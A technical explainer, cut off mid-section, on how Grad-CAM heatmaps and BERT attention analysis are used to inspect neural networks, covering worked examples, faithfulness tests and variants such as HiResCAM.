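# Grad-CAM Heatmaps and BERT Attention Analysis as Tools for Inspecting Deep Networks

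## What these tools look at inside a network

Grad-CAM and attention analysis are two methods of inspecting a trained neural network. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights automatically, so nobody writes down the rules the network follows, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading the weights one by one. Both methods instead examine the intermediate values the network computes as it processes an input.

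Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, applies to image classifiers. Given a photograph and a possible label, such as "dog", it produces a heatmap of the regions that raise the network's score for that label. Attention analysis applies to language models such as BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018. These models compute a representation of each word partly from the words around it, and their attention weights record how much each word draws on each of the others. Researchers study the weights to find out what each part of the model does. BERTology is the wider study of what BERT and its relatives learn and where in the network they store it.

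### An image in a convolutional network

Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM for convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small learned filters over their input and are used mostly for images. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) examined a CNN that they had trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

The input is a square of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for the colours. The first layer has 96 filters, each covering 7 by 7 pixels. At each position, the network multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the filter's weights, adds up the products, and moves the filter two pixels on. The sums for each filter form a grid called a *feature map*, with high values where the image matches the filter's pattern and low values elsewhere. The network then sets negative values to zero and *pools* the map,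 keeping only the largest value from each 3-by-3 neighbourhood. The pooled map is coarser, 55 by 55 here, but it keeps the layout of the photograph, so a high value in its top left corner still comes from something in the top left of the picture.

The second layer slides its filters over the 96 feature maps instead of the pixels, so it can respond to combinations of patterns. Each later layer does the same with the maps from the layer before it. Zeiler and Fergus traced strong responses in each layer back to the pixels that caused them. Layer 2 responded to corners and to edges between colours, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects such as keyboards. The maps shrink along the way, and the last convolutional stage produces 256 maps of 6 by 6 values.

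The network then takes the 9,216 remaining values out of their grid and puts them in one list. It combines them in two further layers and ends with one number per class, called the *class score* or logit. A last step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Methods that explain a prediction usually start from the score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explained in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that this is because the probability of "dog" can rise merely when the scores of other classes fall.

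### What a gradient is

A *gradient* is how much an output changes relative to a tiny change in an internal value or an input. Suppose a toy classifier computes its dog score from two feature-map values, a and b, as 3a − b. With a = 2 and b = 1, the score is 5. Raising a to 2.01 raises the score to 5.03, three times the change in a, so the gradient of the score with respect to a is 3. Raising b to 1.01 instead lowers the score to 4.99, so the gradient with respect to b is −1.

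In the toy example, these gradients are the same for every image. In a deep network, the score depends on its inputs in a much more complicated way, so a value that matters a lot in one photograph may matter little in the next. Simonyan and colleagues therefore treated the gradient as the slope of a straight-line approximation that is good only near the given image. They scored every pixel by the size of its gradient and called the result a saliency map. The term *saliency map* now covers any map that scores the parts of an input by their importance to a model's output, including Grad-CAM's heatmaps. Gradients also take little computation, since a single backward pass through the network yields all of them for one class.

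### A sentence in BERT

BERT is a *transformer*, a type of network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer cuts its input into *tokens* and repeatedly updates each token with information from the others, without using sliding filters. In BERT, a token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. In a vision transformer, it is a patch of an image.

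Given the sentence "The dog chased the ball", BERT adds two special tokens that don't stand for words, [CLS] at the front and [SEP] at the end. [SEP] marks the end of a text and separates the two texts when the input has two, such as a question and a passage. Classifiers built on BERT use the final value of [CLS] as a summary of the whole input. In the smaller of the two models that *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes, each token starts as a list of 768 numbers that encodes which token it is, where it stands and which text it belongs to. This model has 110 million weights and 12 layers with 12 *attention heads* each, or 144 heads in all.

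For every token, a head divides a total of 1 among all the tokens of the input, including the token itself and the special tokens. These shares are the *attention weights*. If a head at the token "chased" assigns 0.7 to "dog" and 0.2 to "ball", it mixes information from the two in a ratio of seven to two, and the mixture goes into the next version of "chased". The 12 heads of a layer run in parallel, each with its own attention weights. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) compares them to the channels of a CNN, which is a fair first picture because both are sets of small detectors that can each pick up something different. The layer combines the heads' outputs, adds the result to the token's old numbers, and passes each token separately through another small network. The next layer repeats the procedure on the updated tokens. After a few layers, the numbers at "chased" contain information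 from the whole sentence, so a weight in layer 8 links two mixtures rather than two single words.

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, with no human labels. They picked 15% of the tokens at random and trained the model to predict them from the words on both sides. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a mask token and 10% with a random token, and left 10% unchanged, so that the model would not depend on the mask, which never occurs in ordinary use. They also trained the model to predict whether the second of two passages had really followed the first, which was true half the time. BERT's attention heads are interesting largely because this training included no grammatical labels. If a head links objects to their verbs, the model learned that pattern by predicting missing words.

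Developers adapt BERT to a single task, such as judging whether a review is favourable, by adding an output layer and continuing to train the model on labelled examples. This fine-tuning changes all of the model's weights, so a description of the attention heads in the original BERT may not apply to a fine-tuned copy.

### What each tool reads

Grad-CAM needs an image, a class and a convolutional layer. It weights each of the layer's feature maps by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, then adds the weighted maps up. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer because later layers lose the spatial layout, and because its filters respond to object parts and not just edges. The result depends on the class chosen. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" covered the cat and the map for "boxer" covered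 the dog.

Because Grad-CAM uses such a deep layer, its heatmaps have low resolution. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used most, the raw heatmap has 14 by 14 cells, and software enlarges it to cover the photograph, which makes it look smooth. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), which applies Grad-CAM to a hand-sign recogniser, uses the same grid. Each cell there corresponds to 16 by 16 pixels, which is fine enough to locate the part of the hand that matters but too coarse to separate the fingers.

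Attention analysis needs neither a class nor a gradient, because the model computes the attention weights whenever it runs. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran BERT on 1,000 random segments of Wikipedia of up to 128 tokens. A full-length segment gives 128 times 128 weights per head, or about 2.4 million over the 144 heads. That is too many to read by eye, so studies of this kind compute statistics over a corpus, such as how often a head's largest weight connects a word to its grammatical partner. Many papers also draw the weights for one sentence, which is easy to do, but Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020), in *A Primer in BERTology*, warn that such drawings often show cherry-picked examples and are not definitive evidence.

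*Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes local explanations, which concern one prediction on one input, from global explanations, which concern how the model works overall. A Grad-CAM heatmap is local. Attention statistics over a corpus are global, although people often treat a plot of the weights for one sentence as a local explanation. The gradients in Grad-CAM are by definition tied to the output, whereas an attention weight describes a step inside the network that may not have affected the answer.

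### Where they came from

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2016; preprint December 2015) introduced class activation mapping, or CAM, the first heatmap method in this family. CAM worked only on networks that average each final feature map (*global average pooling*) and compute the class scores directly from those averages. To use it on existing networks, Zhou and colleagues had to remove the last layers and retrain, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. The resulting maps varied sensibly with the class. On a picture of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round top and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat part below. Grad-CAM (preprint October 2016, conference paper 2017) used gradients in place of CAM's final-layer weights, so it could produce the same kind of map for existing CNNs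 without retraining.

In language processing, Vaswani and colleagues wrote in 2017 that individual attention heads seemed to learn different tasks, and that attention might have the side benefit of making models more interpretable. BERT was released in October 2018 with record results on eleven language tasks. It was free to download, but few people could explain why it worked so well. In 2020, Rogers and colleagues surveyed over 150 studies of it.

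### Looking right and being right

A heatmap over a dog's face can look like a good explanation of the label "dog" without reflecting what the network computed. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes between an explanation's *plausibility*, which is how convincing it is to people, and its *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output.

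In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained an image classifier with some of its connections fixed at zero, so that nothing in the bottom 24% of the picture could affect any class score. A correct heatmap would therefore show no heat in that strip. They then gave the classifier pictures of two animals of the same kind, one above the other, with the lower one mostly inside the strip. Grad-CAM put heat in the strip as well. A viewer who sees heat on both animals has no reason to suspect that the lower part of the map is false.

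An odd-looking map can also be accurate. *GLIMPSE* (2025), a study of models that answer questions about pictures, includes a sports scene in which the map highlighted the surface and lines of the court, while people looked at the players. The model answered correctly, and court markings are good evidence of which sport is being played, so this map may well have been accurate.

Inspection by eye cannot settle whether a map is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg reason that a person who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not need it. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation, and they think this may be worse than any other combination of persuasiveness and faithfulness. They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation simpler than the model loses something,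 so it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is on a given task or kind of input. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes the ideal saliency map as one that marks every region that substantially influences the output, and no other.

### Three different questions

People use these maps to answer different questions and can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) finds no consensus on what a saliency map is for. Explaining why a network labeled a photograph "husky" may require a different map from explaining why it chose "husky" over "Shih Tzu".

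Grad-CAM mainly shows which regions of a particular input raised a particular score. It does not show what the network did with the pixels in those regions. For example, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows saliency maps of one dog photograph for the classes "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", and the maps look essentially the same.

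Understanding what a filter or an attention head does requires examining it across many inputs. One feature map in the fifth layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network responded strongly to pictures that seemed to have little in common. Their method showed that it was responding to the grass in the background. This finding describes the feature map but does not establish that any particular classification depended on grass.

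A map alone cannot show whether the model is at fault, because that depends on what the model was supposed to use. If a classifier identifies dogs by the lawn they stand on, it has learned a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what its makers wanted it to learn. Other changes in the evidence a model uses are harmless. When Zeiler and Fergus covered the face of a Pomeranian with a grey square, their network's top label changed to "tennis ball", and the picture did contain a ball.

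## How Grad-CAM turns gradients into a heatmap

Grad-CAM generalises CAM, which has simpler mathematics. A CAM heatmap is the class score itself, spread out over the image.

### CAM as a rearranged score

CAM requires a network that ends in global average pooling, so the class score is a weighted sum of the averages of the final feature maps. Let Aₖ(i,j) be the value of feature map k in row i and column j, Z the number of cells in a map, and wₖ the weight between map k and the class. The class score is

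S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i,j)

The network averages over locations first and adds over feature maps second. The order makes no difference to the total, so Zhou and colleagues swapped it:

S = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ M(i,j), where M(i,j) = Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(i,j)

M, the class activation map, has one value per cell, and the average of those values is the class score. Many networks also add a constant, the bias, to each score. The bias has no location, so it cannot appear in the map. Zhou and colleagues set it to zero because it made little or no difference to accuracy.

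If two feature maps of two by two cells, written row by row, are A1 = [[2,0],[0,2]] and A2 = [[0,1],[1,0]], their averages are 1 and 0.5. With class weights of 4 and −4, the score is 4 − 2 = 2. The map is 4·A1 − 4·A2 = [[8,−4],[−4,8]], and its four values also average 2. Two cells raise the score and two lower it. These contributions are exact, but only for cells of the last layer. Each of those cells depends on a wide patch of the photograph, and CAM does not calculate how much each pixel in the patch contributes.

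### Grad-CAM step by step

Many CNNs of the time did not end this way. VGG-16, a 16-layer network that Selvaraju and colleagues used for most of their tests, passes its last feature maps through several fully connected layers, so no single weight links a feature map to a class. Grad-CAM uses an average gradient in place of that weight.

The user runs the network on a photograph and picks a class. Grad-CAM takes that class's score y before the softmax and works backwards from it to a chosen convolutional layer. This yields a gradient map Gₖ for every feature map Aₖ, with the same number of cells. Each cell of Gₖ holds the gradient of y with respect to the matching cell of Aₖ. Averaging the gradient map gives one weight per feature map:

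αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Gₖ(i,j)

Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted feature maps and applies a ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ)

Finally, the software rescales L to between 0 and 1, enlarges it to the size of the photograph by blending between neighbouring cells, and overlays it on the photograph in colour.

Suppose the two feature maps above have gradients G1 = [[4,0],[0,0]] and G2 = [[0,−2],[−2,0]]. The values of G1 average 1, and those of G2 average −1. The weighted sum is therefore A1 − A2 = [[2,−1],[−1,2]], which the ReLU turns into [[2,0],[0,2]]. The heatmap would highlight the top left and bottom right corners of the photograph equally, even though G1 is 4 in the top left and 0 in the bottom right. Because averaging the gradients removes such differences, Grad-CAM can highlight regions the network did not use.

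Averaging the gradients loses nothing at the last convolutional layer of a network that CAM can handle. Each cell contributes 1/Z of the pooled average, so the gradient is wₖ/Z in every cell. Before the ReLU, Grad-CAM's map is therefore CAM's map divided by Z, and the rescaling removes the factor of 1/Z. With the class weights of 4 and −4 from the CAM example, the gradients would be 1 and −1 in every cell, and the map before the ReLU would be [[2,−1],[−1,2]], a quarter of the CAM map.

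Many later networks have this structure. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) names ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as examples. For a network like VGG-16, the weights αₖ only approximate the effect of the layers above. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) accordingly describes Grad-CAM as a gradient-based proxy for the network's decision rather than a direct readout of it.

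Grad-CAM takes little compute because it needs one forward pass through the network and part of one backward pass. In *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, Cai (2025) took 30 minutes to produce Grad-CAM maps for all 50,000 images in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Score-CAM, which reruns the network once per feature map instead of using gradients, takes more than 32 hours for the same job.

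### Choosing a layer

Two people can get different heatmaps from the same network and photograph because the user chooses several settings. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on this family of methods. Most keep the weighted sum but differ in how they compute the weights and which layer they use.

Grad-CAM works at any convolutional layer, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps got steadily worse as they moved to earlier layers. Filters in these layers respond to local patterns that many classes share, so the usual choice is the last convolutional layer, which still has a spatial layout. In a 200-layer ResNet, the map changed little between adjacent layers, except where the network reduced the dimensions of its feature maps. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*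 applies the same rule of thumb to other architectures, using the last block before global pooling in a DenseNet and the final stage in Swin-Tiny, an image transformer.

The drawback is low resolution. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, point out that a map cannot show detail finer than one cell, however good its weights are. They reason that an object should cover about four cells, two in each direction. The enlarged map always peaks at a cell's centre, so the peak can miss a smaller object that falls between the centres of neighbouring cells. Four cells are about 2% of the picture on a 14 by 14 grid, but 8% on a 7 by 7 grid.

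They tested this on everyday photographs and on brain scans with small tumours, using their own variant of Grad-CAM. Adding a finer layer to the last one raised the share of maps that peaked inside the object by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest. The benefit disappeared at an object size of between 3.3 and 4.5 cells, close to the prediction, so the last layer alone seems to be enough for large objects. *Winsor-CAM* (2025) combines maps from all the convolutional layers, on the grounds that the last one can miss simpler features that also matter.

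### Choosing a score

The user also decides which class to explain. Many evaluations use the true label, but Cai recommends the predicted one, because users often don't have the true label and want to understand mistakes too. In one example, a ResNet misclassified a tiger shark as a hammerhead. The map for "hammerhead" covered only the tail, which suggests what the network had confused.

Grad-CAM can produce a heatmap for any class, even one to which the network assigns almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues made imperceptible changes to a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 labeled it "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell to about 10⁻²⁰, yet the boxer map still highlighted the dog. They took this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust to such manipulation. It also means that a map that clearly locates an object is not evidence that the network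 assigns that object's class a high probability.

Grad-CAM normally starts from the class score rather than the probability that the softmax computes from it. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to all of them changes no probability. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) shows that this can still change CAM's map. In the toy network, adding 10 to the weight of A2 for every class raises all the scores by 5 and leaves the probabilities the same, but the map changes from [[8,−4],[−4,8]] to [[8,6],[6,8]]. Two cells that counted against the class now count for it. CAM's map accounts exactly for the score, including any amount shared by all classes, which doesn't affect the network's decision.

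*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) exploits this gap by altering a network to add the same amount to every score, where the amount depends on one corner of the last pooling layer. The network's probabilities don't change, but the Grad-CAM maps meant to locate a football become badly distorted. Maps computed from the probabilities are unaffected. Nothing in the softmax prevents ordinary training from leaving a similar shared component in the scores.

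Using probabilities has its own cost, as Cai shows with a short derivation. Let E_c be the map for class c from its score, before the ReLU, and p_c its probability. The map from the probability is then

p_c · Σₖ pₖ · (E_c − Eₖ), summed over all the other classes k

The probability-based map is a weighted sum of differences between the map for the chosen class and the maps for its rivals, so regions that support both cancel out. In Cai's example, the score-based map for "tiger cat" also covered the boxer, while the probability-based map did not. But when the network is almost certain, every pₖ in the formula is close to zero and the map fades. This happened with a picture of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, which the network classified with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. To avoid this, Cai adds the logarithm of the probability to the score and takes the gradient of the sum. Finer-CAM, one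 of the methods that Eshghi and colleagues review, explains the difference between the scores of two similar classes, which suits questions such as why the network chose "husky" over "Shih Tzu".

### Negative values, rescaling and thresholds

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because they wanted only the regions that support the class, and regions with negative values probably belong to other classes. In a test of how well the maps located objects in ImageNet images, using one crop per image, removing the ReLU raised the error from 59.65% to 74.98%. Replacing the average gradient with the maximum raised it only to 59.96%. Some later methods apply a ReLU to each term before adding them up, so evidence against a class can no longer offset evidence for it. Cai argues for keeping the ReLU after the sum, where it removes only the cells whose total contribution is negative.

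The negative values that the ReLU discards can also be informative. Selvaraju and colleagues proposed a *counterfactual* map, which reverses the sign of every gradient and otherwise follows the same procedure. It highlights the regions whose removal should make the network more confident of the class. In the worked example, the weights become −1 and 1, and the result is [[0,1],[1,0]], which is the part the ReLU removed from the ordinary map, with its sign reversed. Skipping the ReLU therefore keeps both kinds of evidence, which can be shown in two colours. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) examines a contrastive version of Grad-CAM that omits the ReLU and takes its gradients from the softmax output.

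Rescaling sets the hottest cell in every map to 1, however strong or weak the evidence behind it, so the colours show only how evidence is distributed within each map. A deep red region in one map may therefore represent a much smaller contribution than a deep red region in another.

Thresholds matter when someone turns the heatmap into a region. Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of the maximum, and Zhou and colleagues kept everything above 20%. *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, instead marks the hottest 20% of each map. This makes maps from different models easy to compare, but the region is the same size whether a detector relies on one small flaw or the whole face. Draelos and Carin warn that a poor threshold can make a map's overlap with an object look worse than it is. For their comparison, they searched for the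 best threshold separately for each method, model and type of object.

### Finer detail and other outputs

A coarse map may show that the network used the cat without showing why it chose "tiger cat". Selvaraju and colleagues therefore combined Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation, an older method that computes gradients all the way back to the pixels and discards negative ones at each ReLU. Guided backpropagation produces crisp outlines, but they look almost the same for every class. *Guided Grad-CAM* enlarges the Grad-CAM map and multiplies it pixel by pixel with the guided backpropagation image. The result for "tiger cat" shows stripes, pointed ears and eyes, and leaves out the dog. Sharp stripes are weaker evidence that the network used stripes than they appear to be, because the highlighted region depends on the class but the detail inside it barely does.

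Grad-CAM works with any output that has a gradient with respect to the feature maps, not just a class score. For an image-captioning model, Selvaraju and colleagues used the caption's log probability. One heatmap highlighted every kite and person mentioned in the caption, even though they were small. Another highlighted a pizza and a man but not the woman nearby, who was not mentioned in the caption.

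Single words were harder. A later version of the Grad-CAM paper describes a test on 1,000 random photographs, with a map for each word that named a visible object. The hottest point fell on the right object only 30.0% of the time, so the kite example alone gives too favorable an impression.

Programs that answer questions about pictures often choose from a fixed list of about 1,000 answers, scoring each answer as a classifier scores a class. Selvaraju and colleagues asked one such program for the colour of a fire hydrant with a red body and a yellow cap. The map for "red" covered the lower part, the map for "yellow" covered the cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. Over 1,374 pairs of questions and images, the maps had a rank correlation of 0.136 with records of where people looked to find the answer. This agreement was slight but better than that of random maps,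 which would score zero.

More recent methods apply the same idea to models without fixed classes. Eshghi and colleagues describe one that explains the list of numbers a system uses to recognise the same person in different photographs. Others explain how well an image matches a written phrase, so their heatmaps depend on the wording.

### How well it did in the original tests

Selvaraju and colleagues published three main measurements alongside their studies with human viewers. The first used the ImageNet localisation challenge, in which a program must name the object and draw a box around it. They drew the box around the largest connected region of the thresholded map. With VGG-16, Grad-CAM had a top-1 error of 56.51%, against 57.20% for CAM and 61.12% for the pixel gradients of Simonyan and colleagues. When the program had five guesses at the class, CAM had a lower error than Grad-CAM,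 45.14% against 46.41%.

Grad-CAM's small lead on the first guess came from leaving a more accurate network intact, not from drawing better boxes. An answer counts only if the class is also right, and CAM's modified network named the wrong class 33.40% of the time, compared with 30.38% for the original network that Grad-CAM used. Among the images that each network classified correctly, these figures imply that about 64% of CAM's boxes were right, compared with about 62% of Grad-CAM's.

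The second test was the *pointing game*, which normally checks whether the hottest point of a map lies on the named object. Selvaraju and colleagues made it harder by requesting maps for the network's five most probable classes, some of which were absent from the picture. A method also scored if it rejected an absent class by producing a map with no value above a threshold. Grad-CAM was right 70.58% of the time, compared with 60.30% for c-MWP, a slower method that passes probabilities back through the network.

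Both tests give higher scores to maps that highlight objects. As Draelos and Carin argue, if a network recognises trains by their tracks, a correct map highlights the tracks and scores lower as a result. High scores show that Grad-CAM is good at finding objects, but they are evidence of its faithfulness only if the network was using the objects.

The third test measured faithfulness more directly. Selvaraju and colleagues covered one patch of a photograph at a time, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared the resulting *occlusion map* with each method's heatmap. Over 2,510 photographs, the average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the earlier methods.

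A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated, so 0.254 is weak agreement. If the values are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.254 means that for two patches picked at random, covering the hotter one lowers the score more about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Grad-CAM beat its rivals, but its heat was a poor guide to how much covering a particular patch would lower the score.

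The occlusion maps may cause part of the disagreement. They change with the size of the patch, and Selvaraju and colleagues chose 35 by 35 pixels as a good balance between sharp and smooth pictures. Covering part of a photograph also creates an image unlike any in the training data, and the ordering is mostly noise among patches that have almost no effect when covered. Even so, the result supports only the claim that Grad-CAM was better than the alternatives of 2016.

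How faithful an explanation is also depends on the network. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) applied Grad-CAM and a second explanation method to 90 trained versions of three CNNs, and found that the explanations were more faithful for ResNet50 and the more recent ConvNeXt than for VGG16. The original figures come largely from VGG16, so they may understate how well Grad-CAM works on newer networks.

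## When Grad-CAM highlights regions the network did not use

Grad-CAM applies one weight to every cell of a feature map, but the layers above may use the same feature map differently in different places. For example, they may use a filter's response to fur at the top of the picture and ignore the same response at the bottom. Because both places get the same weight, Grad-CAM can highlight both.

### The averaging fault in a small example

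The worked example had feature maps A1 = [[2,0],[0,2]] and A2 = [[0,1],[1,0]] with gradients G1 = [[4,0],[0,0]] and G2 = [[0,−2],[−2,0]]. Grad-CAM highlighted the top left and bottom right cells equally. Suppose the network computes the class score from these eight values with one fully connected layer and no bias. The gradients are then that layer's weights, and the score is 4·2 − 2·1 − 2·1 = 4. The bottom right cell of A1 holds a 2, but its weight is 0, so it contributes nothing to the score.

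Raising that 2 to 200 would leave the score at 4, but Grad-CAM's map would change from [[2,0],[0,2]] to [[2,0],[0,200]]. After rescaling, almost all the heat would be on a cell that the network does not use.

Draelos and Carin designed HiResCAM to fix this. It skips the averaging, multiplies each gradient by the feature-map value in the same cell, and adds up the products over all feature maps:

H(i,j) = Σₖ Gₖ(i,j) · Aₖ(i,j)

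In the example, H = [[8,−2],[−2,0]]. The four values add up to the class score of 4, and the bottom right cell is 0. Like Grad-CAM, HiResCAM needs one forward and one backward pass.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues describe Grad-CAM's averaging as an assumption that the gradient is equally strong everywhere, and they measure how much of the gradient this loses. In the example, the squared gradients add up to 24. Replacing every gradient with its map's average, 1 or −1, reduces the sum to 8, a loss of two thirds of the gradient's strength. Their own method keeps the few strongest spatial patterns in the gradients, which places it between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. In brain scans, it put 2.19 times as much heat on the tumour as a map with evenly spread heat would, compared with 2.02 for HiResCAM and 1.65 for Grad-CAM. Locating tumours better doesn't mean that it describes the network better, and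 they prove that HiResCAM reproduces the effect of small changes in the feature maps more accurately than their method does.

### What HiResCAM guarantees

A network with a single fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer computes each class score by multiplying every cell of every feature map by a weight, summing the products, and adding a bias. The gradient of the score with respect to a cell's value is that cell's weight, so HiResCAM, which multiplies each value by its gradient, computes the same products and adds them up at each location. A location is therefore positive in the HiResCAM map exactly when its products together raise the score, and the sum of the map's values plus the bias equals the score.

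The guarantee holds only at the last convolutional layer, and only if one fully connected layer follows it. In VGG-16, which has three, the gradient gives only the slope near the current values, so multiplying it by a value may not give that value's contribution. In 2020, Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method that gave reliably class-specific maps with such a guarantee for every CNN. For sensitive applications, they recommended choosing a network that meets the condition instead of trying to explain one that does not.

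The fault does not arise at the last layer of a network with global average pooling, such as an ordinary ResNet or DenseNet. The gradient there is the same in every cell, so HiResCAM, CAM and Grad-CAM produce matching maps. The fault can occur if someone picks an earlier layer to get a finer grid, because gradients in earlier layers usually differ from cell to cell.

To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin had to build versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling step. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the true contributions for all 20 types of object they tested, while HiResCAM's error was zero, as the proof guarantees. They also showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps. For dogs, workers judged Grad-CAM's highlighted region bigger in 71% of answers and HiResCAM's in 14%. They also chose Grad-CAM's more often for most other classes, although for potted plants they usually chose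 HiResCAM's.

The larger regions also overlapped slightly more with the outlines of the objects, 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet. The averaging fault can therefore improve Grad-CAM's results on tests that give higher scores for covering more of the object.

The error can also make a sound model look bad. Draelos and Carin show chest scans in which a network detected lung abnormalities. HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might reject the network, wrongly believing it had relied on those regions.

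### A network that cannot see the bottom of the picture

Researchers can rarely know which regions of an image a deep network used. Taimeskhanov and colleagues addressed this problem with the partly blinded classifier described earlier. They removed the last pooling layer of VGG-16 so that the final feature maps had 14 by 14 cells, and fixed at zero every weight connecting the bottom nine rows to the first fully connected layer. They then trained the network on ImageNet. Its first guess was right 66.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the zeroed weights, so it was still a realistic classifier.

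Their two-animal pictures came in two sets of 100. Each picture in the first set joined the upper part of one photograph to a bottom strip from another of the same class, and an image generator produced the second set. They measured how much of each map's strength lay in the bottom 24% of the picture, which the network could not see.

| Method | Weight of a feature map | Main cost | Strength in unseen strip: composites | Strength in unseen strip: generated pictures |
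|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient for each cell | One backward pass | 0% | 0% |
| Score-CAM | Score when the map masks the photograph | One forward pass per feature map | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | Drop in score without the map | One partial forward pass per feature map | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | One backward pass | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, counting active cells more | One backward pass | 23.8% | 22.8% |
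| Grad-CAM++ | Average of adjusted positive gradients | One backward pass | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | Weights that maximise the masked photograph's score | An optimisation for each photograph | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | Main pattern in the feature maps, whatever the class | One forward pass | 51.7% | 55.8% |

To get these percentages, Taimeskhanov and colleagues took the square root of the sum of squared heat values in the strip and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map. The percentages are therefore not shares of the total heat, and a map with the same heat everywhere would score 49%. Grad-CAM's 22.7% is well below that, so its maps did favour the visible part of the picture. Its score varied a lot between pictures, with a standard deviation of 13.4 points. Eigen-CAM did no better than an even map.

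HiResCAM's zero follows from the design of the experiment. The blocked weights are zero, so the gradients in the bottom nine rows are zero too, and so are the products. The result shows that HiResCAM avoids this particular error, but not that the rest of its map is right, because the guarantee does not apply to this network, which has three fully connected layers.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simpler network with random weights. It has one convolutional layer and one linear layer, and it doesn't use the lower half of the picture. If the network has more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected heat is above zero wherever the picture isn't black, including in the unused half. With random weights, the weighted sum in any cell is as likely to be positive as negative. The ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, so the average is positive. The theorem covers only untrained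 networks, so the experiment with the trained classifier is the stronger evidence.

HiResCAM has the opposite problem in this experiment. Its enlarged map is blank over the bottom 61% of the picture, but only 24% of the picture has no effect on the score. The other 37% affects it. Each cell of the last layer depends on a patch of the photograph (its *receptive field*) much larger than the square it covers in the heatmap, so pixels well below the fifth row of cells still influence the cells above. HiResCAM's guarantee covers only cells of the feature maps, so a blank area in its heatmap does not mean that the network ignored the pixels under it.

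### Changing the weight but keeping the average

Most other variants of Grad-CAM keep one weight per feature map and change how they calculate it. The small example shows why this doesn't remove the fault.

Grad-CAM++ is designed for pictures with several objects of the same class, where Grad-CAM often highlights only some of them. It sets negative gradients to zero, multiplies each positive one by a factor based on the second and third derivatives of the score, and averages the results. In the example, A2 has only negative gradients and gets a weight of 0, so the map is a multiple of A1. After rescaling, it matches Grad-CAM's, with equal heat in the top left and bottom right. Because its weights are never negative here, no feature map can cancel heat from another, which may be why Grad-CAM++ put more heat in the unseen strip than Grad-CAM did. Another weakness, according to *Reliable Explanations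 or Random Noise?* (2026), is that a tiny change in the picture can flip the sign of a near-zero gradient and switch its term on or off.

XGrad-CAM takes an average in which cells with high values count for more:

wₖ = Σᵢⱼ Gₖ(i,j) · Aₖ(i,j) / Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i,j)

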